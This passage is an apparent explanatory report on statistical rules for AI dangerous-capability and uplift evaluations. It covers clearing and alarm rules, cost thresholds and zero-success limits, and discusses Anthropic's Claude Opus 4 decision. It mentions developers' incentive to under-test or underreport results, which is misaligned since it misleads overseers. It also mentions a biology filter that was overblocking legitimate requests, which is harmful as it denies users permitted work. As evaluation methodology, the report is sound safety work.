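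The papers call the interval rule "conventional", the threshold rule "distance-only" and the minimum-effect test "interval-based". The both-conditions rule matches the interval rule at low power and the threshold rule at high power. This is expected because nominal power is about 50% at the point where it switches from one to the other. The interval rule does badly in high-powered studies with no relevant effect because it detects real differences that are too small to matter.

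At low power, the threshold rule finds 88.0% of relevant effects, but it is wrong almost half the time when there is no relevant effect. The both-conditions rule instead misses almost half of the relevant effects. Goodman and colleagues still consider it a good compromise, because it mistakes fairly few irrelevant effects for relevant ones at every level of power and finds roughly as many relevant effects as the interval rule does. They also caution that a single result from any of these rules is a clue, not a definitive conclusion.

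Dreher and colleagues add that researchers can usually recognise the low-powered studies in which the rule misses many effects. But they object that researchers can't easily control the rule's false discovery rate, the share of its calls that are wrong. If relevant and irrelevant effects are equally common, the rate is 14.2% at low power, 17.3% at medium power and 9.1% at high power, so a study with more power can produce less trustworthy calls. Lowering the significance level helps little, because above the crossover most verdicts depend on the minimum. They advise researchers who want a low false discovery rate to use the rule only at high power.

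Their alternative is a test that averages over all the effects too small to matter, weighted by how plausible each one is. In the simulation, it wrongly called 4.9% of irrelevant effects relevant and missed 34.2% of relevant ones. The corresponding error rates were 11.6% and 25.0% for the both-conditions rule, and 0.6% and 52.5% for the minimum-effect test. But the new test's 5% false-positive rate holds only if the assumed weights are about right, and the researchers knew the true weights in the simulation.

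These comparisons depend on the mix of effects in the simulation, where 45.2% of studies had no relevant effect. Across all studies, the threshold rule was right most often, at 85.3%, followed by the both-conditions rule at 81.1%, the minimum-effect test at 71.0% and the interval rule at 69.2%. If each rule's error rates stayed the same, the both-conditions rule would be right more often than the threshold rule once about 65% of studies had no relevant effect. The minimum-effect test would be right more often than either once that share reached about 71%.

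False discovery rates depend even more on the share of studies that have a relevant effect. If only one study in ten has one and the rates in the table still hold, about 60% of calls under the both-conditions rule would be wrong at low power, and nearly half at high power. Under the minimum-effect test, about 26% would be wrong at low power and about 4% at high power.

Dreher and colleagues also tried a bell curve of true averages centred on 100 with the same spread. The results hardly changed, with the false discovery rate of the both-conditions rule rising from 11.3% to 11.8%. However, large effects were common in that version too, unlike in a set of safety evaluations where most models provide little uplift.

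### The dual-criterion design for drug trials

Drug developers use a both-conditions rule in phase II trials, which test whether a drug works well enough to justify a larger and more expensive phase III trial. Roychoudhury and colleagues call it the dual-criterion design. The verdict is "go" if the estimate is significant and reaches the clinical minimum, and "no-go" if it meets neither condition. If it meets only one, the result is inconclusive, and the developers consider other evidence, such as side effects and results in subgroups.

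An estimate is inconclusive if it passes the either-condition rule but not the both-conditions rule. The invented trial's estimate of 16 points would be inconclusive, because it lies between the two rules' cut-offs of 10 and 17 points. In a trial with 50 people per group and rates near 50%, the probability of an inconclusive result is 13% if the model has no effect and about a third if the true effect is 10 or 20 points.

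One of their examples is a trial of a lung cancer drug. Patients on standard treatment went about five months before their disease progressed or they died, and experts judged that the drug had to add at least two months. This corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.7, meaning that progression or death occurs at 70% of the usual rate. A "go" required an estimated ratio of 0.7 or lower and a one-sided p-value of 0.1 or lower.

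The crossover for this trial was 52 events, where an event is one patient's progression or death. The developers planned for 70 to increase the chance of a "go" for a drug that clearly exceeds the minimum:

| True hazard ratio | "Go" with 52 events | "Go" with 70 events | Inconclusive with 70 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 74% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| 1.0 (no effect) | 10% | 7% | 3% |

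With 70 events, a result is inconclusive only when the estimate is significant but falls short of the minimum. The false-alarm rate is 6.8%, which is the figure in the paper's table and follows from the normal approximation. The paper's text mistakenly gives 3.2%, which is the probability of an inconclusive result when the drug has no effect.

The design also works without a comparison group, as in another lung cancer trial with 25 patients. The developers required a 95% probability that the response rate was at least 7.5% and a central estimate of at least 17.5%, both calculated with a Bayesian method. Five responders would meet both conditions, with an estimate of 18.7% and a probability of 96.7%, while four would meet neither. With 36 patients, the result would be inconclusive if six responded, because the probability would reach 95.4% but the estimate would be only 15.8%. *BOP2-DC* (Zhao,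 Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a later Bayesian design for phase II trials that also uses both criteria.

### The 2020 standard for COVID-19 vaccines

In June 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a standard for COVID-19 vaccines that was stricter than a both-conditions rule. A vaccine's estimated efficacy, the percentage by which it reduces cases compared with a placebo, had to be at least 50%, and the lower limit of the confidence interval had to be above 30%, not just above zero. *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020), a presentation to the FDA's advisers, confirms that the same figures applied to emergency authorisation.

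Fink explains that a weakly effective vaccine could do more harm than good. People might feel protected and take fewer precautions, and the vaccine could make it harder to develop better ones. It could also become the standard of comparison for later vaccines, which might then be approved even if they were slightly worse. The more vaccines developers tested, the greater the risk that a weak one would be approved.

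The 30% limit greatly increased the number of cases a trial needed. Suppose the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size and the estimated efficacy is exactly 50%, so one third of the cases are in the vaccine group. By the usual approximation for rare events, the lower limit of a 95% interval rises above zero with about 36 cases, but it takes about 153 cases to rise above 30%. With 100 cases, the estimated efficacy would have to be about 55% to meet the standard.

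The FDA later dropped the 50% minimum. Updated guidance instead asks developers to justify their estimates and intervals, according to a news summary on Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

The 2020 vaccine standard is a compromise between the both-conditions rule and the minimum-effect test. All three require the estimate to be at least the higher of δ and L + 1.96 SE, where L is the value the interval has to exclude. L is zero for the both-conditions rule, δ for the minimum-effect test and three fifths of δ for the vaccine standard. A safety evaluator who applied the same proportions to a 10-point minimum would require an estimate of at least 10 points and an interval entirely above 6 points. With success rates near 50%, an estimate of exactly 10 points would meet that standard only with at least 1,200 people per group, compared with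 about 192 under the both-conditions rule.

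## Raising an alarm and clearing a system: the costs of each error

The FDA's standard put the burden of proof on vaccine developers, because a trial with too few cases could not meet it. The interval rule likewise puts the burden on a developer who claims that a new filter works. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, the burden falls on whoever claims that the model is dangerous, and a small study will often find no effect even when the rise in success is large.

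*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the same convention in medicine, where the usual advice is to keep the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one works equally well. This protects patients from unproven treatments. In a safety evaluation, however, the same convention clears a new model when the results are inconclusive.

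The rule also rewards weak testing. Ho and Berg note that developers arguably have an incentive to test too little or to underreport results, since a worrying result means extra safety work. A developer who hopes to report "no significant uplift" can make that result more likely by recruiting fewer participants.

### Clearing a system only on evidence

Evaluators can reverse the burden of proof by clearing a system only if the upper limit of the confidence interval is below δ. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Unlike an equivalence test, it sets no lower limit on the effect, because a model that makes novices less successful doesn't add to the danger being measured.

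In the invented trial, evaluators cannot clear the model because the upper limit of about 33 points is far above the 10-point minimum. They cannot raise an alarm under the interval rule either. With a standard error of 8.8 points, they would need an estimate below about −7 to clear the model, so they could not clear it even if both groups did equally well.

The clearing rule wrongly clears a model with a true effect of exactly δ at most 2.5% of the time, at any sample size. But small trials seldom clear harmless models. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, the chance of clearing a model with no effect is 11% with 25 people per group, 17% with 50 and 81% with 400, so under this rule a developer with a harmless model benefits from running a larger trial. The interval rule has the same chances of detecting a true 10-point effect, because in both cases the true effect is 10 points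 away from the value the interval must exclude.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the Claude 4 system card between "rule-out" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold of concern, and "rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. For two long automated virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the concern out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. These cut-offs apply to the score itself, so they don't become harder to meet when there is little data, as they would if the whole confidence interval had to meet them.

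### Weighing the two errors

Many small trials will neither raise an alarm nor clear the model, but the developer still has to decide whether to add protections. Let q be the probability, given the data, that the effect is at least δ. Let C_false be the cost of adding protections when the effect is smaller than δ, which counts as a false alarm here, and let C_miss be the cost of not adding them when the effect is at least δ.

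Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

q > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for raising an alarm is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Evaluators need only this ratio, which is easier to debate than the cost of a catastrophe in dollars.

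They also need q, which a p-value does not supply. The invented trial's p-value of 0.07 doesn't mean that the model is 93% likely to be dangerous. To calculate q, evaluators have to assume how plausible effects of different sizes were before the trial:

| Assumption before the trial | Probability that the effect is at least 10 points |
|---|---|
| All effects equally plausible | 75% |
| Bell curve centred on zero, standard deviation 10 points | 44% |
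| Bell curve centred on zero, standard deviation 5 points | 8% |

With a 20% bar, the developer should act under either of the first two assumptions. Someone who starts out confident that models barely help novices would not act, so people who disagree about the verdict may do so because they started from different assumptions. Publishing the result under several assumptions at least lets readers see this.

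If all effects were equally plausible beforehand, the cost rule would become a cut-off for the estimate. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be δ itself, which is the threshold rule. With a 20% bar, it would be 0.84 standard errors below δ, or about 2.6 points in the invented trial.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find what costs would justify the interval rule. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, they are:

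| People per group | Bar implied by the interval rule | Implied cost of a false alarm relative to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 8.5 times |
| 50 | 83% | 4.9 times |
| 100 | 71% | 2.4 times |
| 200 | 48% | 0.9 times |
| 400 | 19% | 0.24 times |

An evaluator who uses the interval rule with 25 people per group acts as if needless protections were 8.5 times as bad as a missed danger, but with 400, only about a quarter as bad. Recruiting more people doesn't change how bad either error is, so the interval rule can match an evaluator's real priorities only by coincidence.

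### Choosing by the estimate

The cost rule treats every miss as equally bad, whether the true effect is 11 points or 40. In *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, Manski and Tetenov (2016) study how doctors should choose between treatments after a trial, and they count larger mistakes as larger losses. They argue that statistical power is only loosely connected to choosing well. A significance test limits how often errors occur without accounting for how much harm each one does, and the theory behind it gives no reason for the customary error rates.

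Their alternative comes from statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Manski (2026) explains in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that Wald judged a decision rule by its average outcome over repeated samples. A rule's regret is how far that average falls short of what someone who knew the truth would achieve. The minimax-regret criterion is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. For two treatments tested in groups of equal size, this means choosing whichever did better in the trial, even if the difference is not significant.

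To apply this to safety, suppose that protections are worthwhile only if the effect exceeds δ, and that the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to how far the effect is from δ. Choosing the better treatment then corresponds to adding protections when the estimate is at least δ, which is the threshold rule.

With 50 people per group, a minimum effect (δ) of 10 points and success rates near 50%, the worst case for the threshold rule is a true effect about 7.5 points above or below δ. The rule is wrong 23% of the time there, for an average loss of 1.7 points. The worst case for the interval rule is a true effect of about 21 points, 11 above δ, which the rule misses 44% of the time, for an average loss of 4.9 points. The threshold rule errs often when the true effect is close to δ, but each of those errors causes only a small loss.

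This approach also changes how large a trial needs to be. In the medical version, where the better treatment is the one with the higher success rate, keeping the worst average loss to 1 percentage point takes about 145 patients per group if doctors choose the treatment with the higher estimated success rate. It takes about 3,500 per group if they adopt the new treatment only when it passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

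These results depend on the assumed losses. The calculation counts a point of missed danger as no worse than a point of needless protection, and few people would accept that for a weapons evaluation. If a point of missed danger is instead four times as bad, the minimax-regret cut-off moves about half a standard error below δ, to 5.4 points in the invented trial. Losses from misuse may also rise much faster than the effect. An average over repeated decisions is less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic, because later successes would not make up for it.

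### What zero successes can show

Some evaluations measure how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, with no second condition for comparison. If the true rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 50 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. A common shortcut for this limit is 3/n, which gives 6%. The Wilson limit for the filter that blocked all 50 attacks is higher, at about 7%, mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval.

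| Trials without a success | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Published claims sometimes rest on very few trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits claims by AI developers that a model lacked a capability or stayed within a limit. OpenAI's card for o3-mini reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task, which gives an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 tries at each. Counting each challenge as one trial, the upper limit is 53%, assuming the four are a random sample of such challenges. The claims selected from Amazon, xAI and Meta gave no number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a limit.

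*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML) treats a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test. Evaluators choose a rate p₀ that would be unacceptable, run n independent trials and count k successes. They may claim that the capability is absent, meaning that it occurs less often than p₀, only if k or fewer successes would be unlikely if the true rate were p₀. The paper derives exact versions of this test for small samples, and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the test to published data and conclude that several widely cited evaluations have too little statistical power for the policy claims attached to them.

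The binomial distribution gives the number of trials needed to support a claim that the rate is below a chosen p₀. At the 5% level, 29 trials without a success support a claim that the rate is below 10%. The same claim takes 59 trials for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are minimums, because more trials are needed if the model succeeds even once. If p₀ is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%, the model has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a success. With 124 trials, evaluators can allow up to two successes at the same 5% level, and the model's chance of passing rises to 87%.

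For very rare failures, even hundreds of clean trials are weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 trials without a harmful output and compares two possible failure rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result has a 59% probability at the higher rate and a 77% probability at the lower. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. One harmful output would raise that figure to 61%.

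All these limits apply only to the model as tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out its best performance. Further training, better tools or a new way of prompting may let the model succeed at tasks it failed before, and more trials under the same conditions can't rule this out.

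Developers can partly allow for this with a margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) holds that an argument based on a model's inability is conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. Shah and colleagues note that evaluations cannot run constantly, so the margin also has to last until the next test. Suppose evaluators expect better tools to add up to 5 points to a model's effect. With a δ of 10 points, they would clear the model only if the upper limit of the confidence interval were below 5 points. At success rates near 50%, an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model would then require almost 1,600 people per group, compared with about 390 without the margin.

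### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 drew on a much smaller plan-drafting trial, with 8 to 10 people per group. The Claude 4 system card gives average scores of 25% ± 13% for people with only the internet, 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that the average score was 1.70 times the internet-only group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4.

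According to the card, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Both models' estimated ratios were in the acceptable range. However, Anthropic judged the Opus 4 result close enough to the limit that it could not rule out needing its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

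The clearing rule supports that judgement. The description of the trial doesn't define the ± figures, which could be standard deviations, 95% margins or standard errors. With nine people per group and a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio, the 95% intervals would be roughly:

| Meaning of the ± figures | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
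| 95% margins | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard errors | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The upper limit for Opus 4 is above 2.8 however the figures are interpreted, so the trial could not clear it. The upper limit for Sonnet 4 is below 2.8 only if the figures are standard deviations. The approximation is crude for groups this small, but the trial alone gives at best a fragile case for clearing Sonnet 4.

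Anthropic considered other evidence alongside the trial. On one of the long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 80% rule-in line, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Red-teamers from Deloitte noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process. Other evidence was more reassuring. Every participant in the trial made critical errors, and Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its existing protections and Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it called a "precautionary, provisional action" because it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

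Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, criticise how little outsiders can check. Anthropic did not explain where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from, and it did not publish the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg say the process behind the final decision is arguably opaque too. They also point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, so the trial could never have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

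They still consider the decision largely justified, because the evidence left it plausible, but did not show, that Opus 4 could help amateurs build weapons. They found no clear risk threshold for any individual evaluation by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so their criticism applies even more strongly to other developers. In a Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers, only Anthropic was listed with a human uplift trial.

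### When precaution keeps raising alarms

One objection to precaution is that small studies will trigger it too often. With 50 people per group, a minimum effect of 10 percentage points and success rates near 50%, the clearing rule would fail to clear 83% of models that have no effect. If all effect sizes are treated as equally plausible beforehand, the cost rule with a 20% bar would call for protections on 44% of models that have no effect. An alarm raised for nearly half of such models gives developers little information, and they may learn to ignore it.

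With 400 people per group, the two figures fall to 19% and 2%. But larger trials help little when a model's true effect is just below δ. For an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true 8-point effect, a trial would need about 9,800 people per group.

An alarm need not lead to the most drastic response. Each response has its own false-alarm cost and its own C_miss, which is the harm that the response would have prevented. Suppose that extra monitoring would prevent harm worth 19 times its cost, a filter would prevent harm worth 4 times its cost, and cancelling a release would prevent harm worth exactly its cost. The bars are then 5%, 20% and 50%. If the probability that the effect is at least δ is 44%, as in the invented trial under the middle assumption, the developer should add the monitoring and the filter but not cancel the release.

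Protections can also be provisional, so that a false alarm does harm only until better evidence arrives. For example, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had been blocking a lot of legitimate work. A provisional precaution can easily become permanent unless developers set a date or a standard of evidence for reviewing it.

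Anthropic used a graded response when it released its newest models. Its September 2026 system card describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic already treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so it no longer needs a trial with novices to justify protections at that level. The open question is whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, relying heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

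Such a judgement has no standard error, and someone must state a probability before applying either the clearing rule or the cost rule to it. The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes in August. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the process for making such decisions was breaking down.

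## Estimates above the minimum whose intervals include zero

A developer can add provisional protections without deciding whether an effect is real, but someone still has to report the result. This is hardest for a threshold-only result, such as the one in the invented trial, where the estimate of 16 points exceeded the 10-point minimum but the interval included zero, running from about −1 to +33.

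Evaluators could count the effect as real, since 16 points is the best single guess from the data and requiring significance would miss most 10-point effects in a trial this size. They could count it as no effect, which keeps false alarms at a known, low rate. They could call the question undecided and collect more data, which claims no more than the trial showed. They could weigh the result against what they already knew about similar models, as people do with most other evidence. Or they could take a precaution until a better trial ends, which is easy to defend if the burden is small.

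The likelihood ratio limits how much any of these treatments can claim. It is the number of times more probable the estimate x is if the true effect is θ than if it is zero:

likelihood ratio = exp( [x² − (x − θ)²] / 2SE² )

In the invented trial, an estimate of 16 points is about four times as probable if the true effect is 10 points as it is if there is no effect. Any estimate of at least δ is closer to δ than to zero, so a threshold-only result always favours an effect of δ over no effect. The support is never strong, because the estimate is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Even under the best-fitting effect, which is one equal to the estimate, the result is less than exp(1.96²/2), or about 6.8, times as probable as it is under no effect. Reporting "no effect" therefore gets the direction of the evidence wrong, but the evidence is too weak to justify reporting "a real effect".

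### Counting the result as real: the What Works Clearinghouse

Education researchers have tried the first treatment on a large scale. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education programme, reviews studies of teaching methods and rates the methods for schools. Its *Intervention Rating Scheme* set a default minimum effect of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The scheme counted any effect at least that large as "substantively important", even if it was not statistically significant.

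A method received the top rating, "positive effects", only if two or more studies found statistically significant positive effects. For the next rating, "potentially positive", one study with a substantively important effect was enough, provided that no study found an effect in the opposite direction and that inconclusive studies did not outnumber favourable ones. A method could therefore receive the second-highest rating from a single small study whose effect was above the minimum but not statistically significant.

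Slavin, an education researcher, criticised the rule in HuffPost's *“Substantively Important” Isn’t Substantive. It Also Isn’t Important*, using an analysis by his graduate student Amanda Inns of every reading and mathematics study the Clearinghouse had accepted. Of 339 outcomes rated positive or potentially positive, 155 (46%) were not statistically significant and qualified only because the effect exceeded 0.25. The rule also accounted for 26 of 36 negative or potentially negative ratings.

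Results that met the threshold but were not significant tended to come from the smallest studies. When researchers assigned students individually, the median sample was 48 students for these results, 74 for significant results and 86 for results that were neither significant nor above the threshold. When they assigned whole classes or schools, the medians were 10, 17 and 33 groups.

With 48 students in two equal groups and no adjustment for earlier test scores, the standard error is about 0.29 standard deviations. A useless method would reach 0.25 by chance 19% of the time. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students makes this more likely. Slavin describes a mathematics programme that earned its rating from one study of 70 students in four classrooms. If test scores within a class correlate at 0.20, the Clearinghouse's default assumption, a useless programme would reach 0.25 in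 such a study about 31% of the time.

Each of these studies is weak evidence that a programme works, and several together can be strong evidence, so Slavin goes too far in concluding that they reveal nothing of value about whether the programmes work. His figures also show how often the rule decided a rating, but not how often the rating was wrong, which depends on how many of the methods work. Suppose one safety evaluation in ten involves a true 10-point effect and the rest involve none, with 50 people per group and success rates near 50%. About 78% of threshold-only results would then come from models with no effect. If half the evaluations involved a true effect, the figure would be 29%.

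He makes a better point when he notes that studies with fewer than 100 students report effects about three times as large as those with more than 1,000. An estimate above the minimum whose interval includes zero is therefore probably too high as well as uncertain. Some of the difference may be real, because a programme may work better when its inventors teach it to 50 children than when 50 schools adopt it. Selecting high estimates also exaggerates significant results, and in a small study it exaggerates them more.

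The Clearinghouse dropped the category in Version 4.1 of its handbooks, published in January 2020. What Works Clearinghouse's *Questions and Answers About Changes in WWC Version 4.1 Standards and Procedures* gives two reasons. First, reviewers would now pool the estimates from all studies of a method and test the average, instead of counting favourable studies. Pooling gives the test more power. Second, the Department of Education's definitions of evidence, adopted in 2017, relied on an effect's sign and significance, not its size. A federal notice from the Department of Education (2020) confirms the removal and the switch to pooling. Neither document mentions false alarms as a reason.

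Pooling separates cases that the old scheme treated alike. Take two invented sets of four studies, each study with 48 students:

| Estimates, in standard deviations | Old rating | Pooled estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| +0.35, +0.35, +0.35, +0.35 | Potentially positive | +0.35 (+0.07 to +0.63) |
| +0.40, +0.30, +0.10, −0.10 | Potentially positive | +0.18 (−0.11 to +0.46) |

No single study in either set is significant, but when pooled, the first four show an effect and the second four do not. Safety evaluators can seldom pool trials this way because each trial usually tests a new model. Averaging results from a 2024 model and a 2026 model assumes that both give the same amount of help. If capabilities are rising, the average will understate the danger of the newer model.

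### Magnitude-based inference in sports science

Sports scientists, who also work with small samples, developed a more elaborate way to use estimates that exceed the minimum but whose intervals include zero. Magnitude-based inference, which its proponents now call magnitude-based decisions, sorts effects by the chance that they are large enough to matter. An effect is "possibly" substantial if that chance is above 25%, "likely" above 75%, "very likely" above 95% and "most likely" above 99.5%. The method calculates this chance from the confidence interval by assuming that all true effects were equally plausible before the study.

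Hopkins (2020) sets out the version for treatments in *Magnitude-Based Decisions as Hypothesis Tests*. A coach or doctor may consider using a treatment if the chance of a worthwhile benefit is above 25% and the chance of a harmful effect is below 0.5%. In the invented trial, a rise of at least 10 points replaces the benefit, and a fall of at least 10 points replaces the harm. The chances are 75.1% and 0.2%, so the result meets both conditions and narrowly qualifies for the label "likely".

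The method's proponents claimed that it had lower error rates than ordinary significance tests. *Moving beyond magnitude based inferences* (Lakens, 2018) reports that Kristin Sainani showed this claim rested on incorrect definitions of the two errors. With the correct definitions, the method's false-alarm rate is often much higher than a standard test's, depending on the sample size and the chosen minimum. Critics put it at two to six times the standard rate in the small-to-moderate samples that the proponents recommend.

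To pass, an estimate must be above both δ − 0.67 SE, so that the chance of benefit exceeds 25%, and 2.58 SE − δ, so that the chance of harm stays below 0.5%. The false-alarm rate is highest when these two cut-offs are equal, which happens at a standard error of 0.615δ. An estimate then passes if it is more than 0.95 standard errors above zero, which happens 17% of the time when the true effect is zero. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, that standard error corresponds to about 132 people per group. The same calculation gives the method's minimum recommended sample size, so researchers who use exactly that size get the highest false-alarm rate.

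Hopkins accepts the 17% figure, compared with 5% for a standard two-sided test, and that the rate approaches 75% when the true effect is just below the minimum. He replies that most of these results are labelled only "possibly" or "likely", so readers should not mistake them for firm findings. When no treatment decision is involved, he counts an error only if the whole 90% interval lies beyond the minimum but the true effect does not. In his simulations with 10 people per group, this happened 5.8% of the time. *The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference*, an earlier reply to Sainani, also defends the method as "a valid, robust approach".

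This defence depends on people keeping the labels, and Hopkins concedes that researchers have left them out and presented the effects as definite. *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science* (2020) notes that hundreds of papers used the method although no journal had published it after peer review by statisticians. *Sports Metaresearch* (2025) cites the method as a well-known example of well-intentioned but flawed statistics. A safety report that calls a result "possibly dangerous" faces the same risk, since a headline or a summary for executives can easily omit "possibly".

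### Counting the result as no effect

A developer who treats every non-significant result as zero has a simple standard that is hard to loosen after seeing the data. Lohse (2022) gives some support for this in *No Estimation without Inference*, recalling that after the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values, authors overstated their conclusions well beyond what significance tests would have allowed.

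An effect that matters can still produce a non-significant result. Hopkins discusses a trial in which cyclists received injections of EPO, a hormone that increases the supply of red blood cells. Their average power in a 45-minute test rose by 5.9 watts more than that of cyclists on a placebo, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 12.7 watts. The researchers concluded that the hormone did not affect performance in this test.

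The rise was 1.1%, and Hopkins puts the smallest change that matters to elite cyclists at 1.0%, enough to win one extra medal in every ten races. The estimate was therefore above the minimum, but its interval included zero and had an upper limit more than twice the minimum. Hopkins calls the conclusion untenable and labels the effect "possibly" positive, with a 54% chance of exceeding the minimum.

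Lohse defends significance tests, but he proposes correcting this mistake by teaching people to use equivalence and non-inferiority tests, both of which the invented trial fails.

### Weighing the result against prior knowledge

What evaluators believed before a trial affects both the best estimate of the effect and the chance that the effect is at least δ. If they expected effects in the invented trial to follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the shrinkage formula multiplies the estimate by 100/(100 + 78), or 0.56, where 100 is the square of that standard deviation and 78 is the square of the 8.8-point standard error. The best estimate falls from 16 points to about 9, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

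| Belief before the trial | Best estimate | Chance of any rise | Chance of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects equally plausible | 16 points | 96% | 75% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 20 points | 13 | 95% | 66% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 points | 9 | 91% | 44% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 points | 4 | 81% | 8% |

Under all four starting points, the model probably helps novices at least a little. Whether it helps enough to matter depends on the starting point. Under the third, the best estimate is just below the minimum effect, δ, although the raw estimate was above it. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model helps, but very weak evidence about whether the effect reaches δ.

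The third row is a reasonable default for a model that resembles its predecessors, if their trials found effects of a few points either way. It would be a poor choice for a model that has just improved sharply on biology tests. Evaluators have to write down the belief they choose before seeing the data, because otherwise they can reach almost any verdict by adjusting the curve.

An unusual prior can turn a threshold-only result into evidence of no effect. *Accepting the Null* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes a psychology experiment that found a huge effect of 2.14 standard deviations. Other researchers repeated it with only 14 participants and found an effect of 0.26. One Bayesian method bases its prior on the original study, so it compares "no effect" with "a huge effect". An estimate of 0.26 then strongly supports "no effect".

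Simonsohn prefers to ask whether the new data rule out every effect the original study could have detected. The repeat study's interval extended to 1.14 standard deviations, an effect the original would have detected more than 99% of the time, so he calls the repeat inconclusive. Under the Clearinghouse's old default of 0.25, the same estimate would have counted as substantively important. He describes his preference as a matter of taste, but "inconclusive" is the only one of the three verdicts that reflects how little data there was with 14 participants.

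### Planning the follow-up

Calling a result undecided is useful only if the next trial is large enough to decide it. Evaluators often size the next trial on the effect they have just observed. With each group's own success rate, the interval rule's sample-size formula for 80% power becomes

n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the true success rates are 20% and 36%, as observed in the invented trial, the formula gives 120 people per group. But a high estimate prompted the follow-up, and high estimates are usually too high. If the true effect is 10 points, a follow-up with 120 per group has only about a 44% chance of a significant result. The evaluators would more likely than not get a second non-significant result, and they might wrongly think it refutes the first trial.

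To detect a true rise from 20% to 30% with 80% power, evaluators need 291 people per group. If they planned around the 9-point estimate in the third row of the table instead, they would need about 355. Planning around δ is simpler because δ comes from the decision and does not depend on chance variation in the first trial.

| People per group | Chance of detecting a 10-point rise | Chance of clearing a model with no effect |
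|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 24% |
| 120 | 44% | 49% |
| 291 | 80% | 85% |

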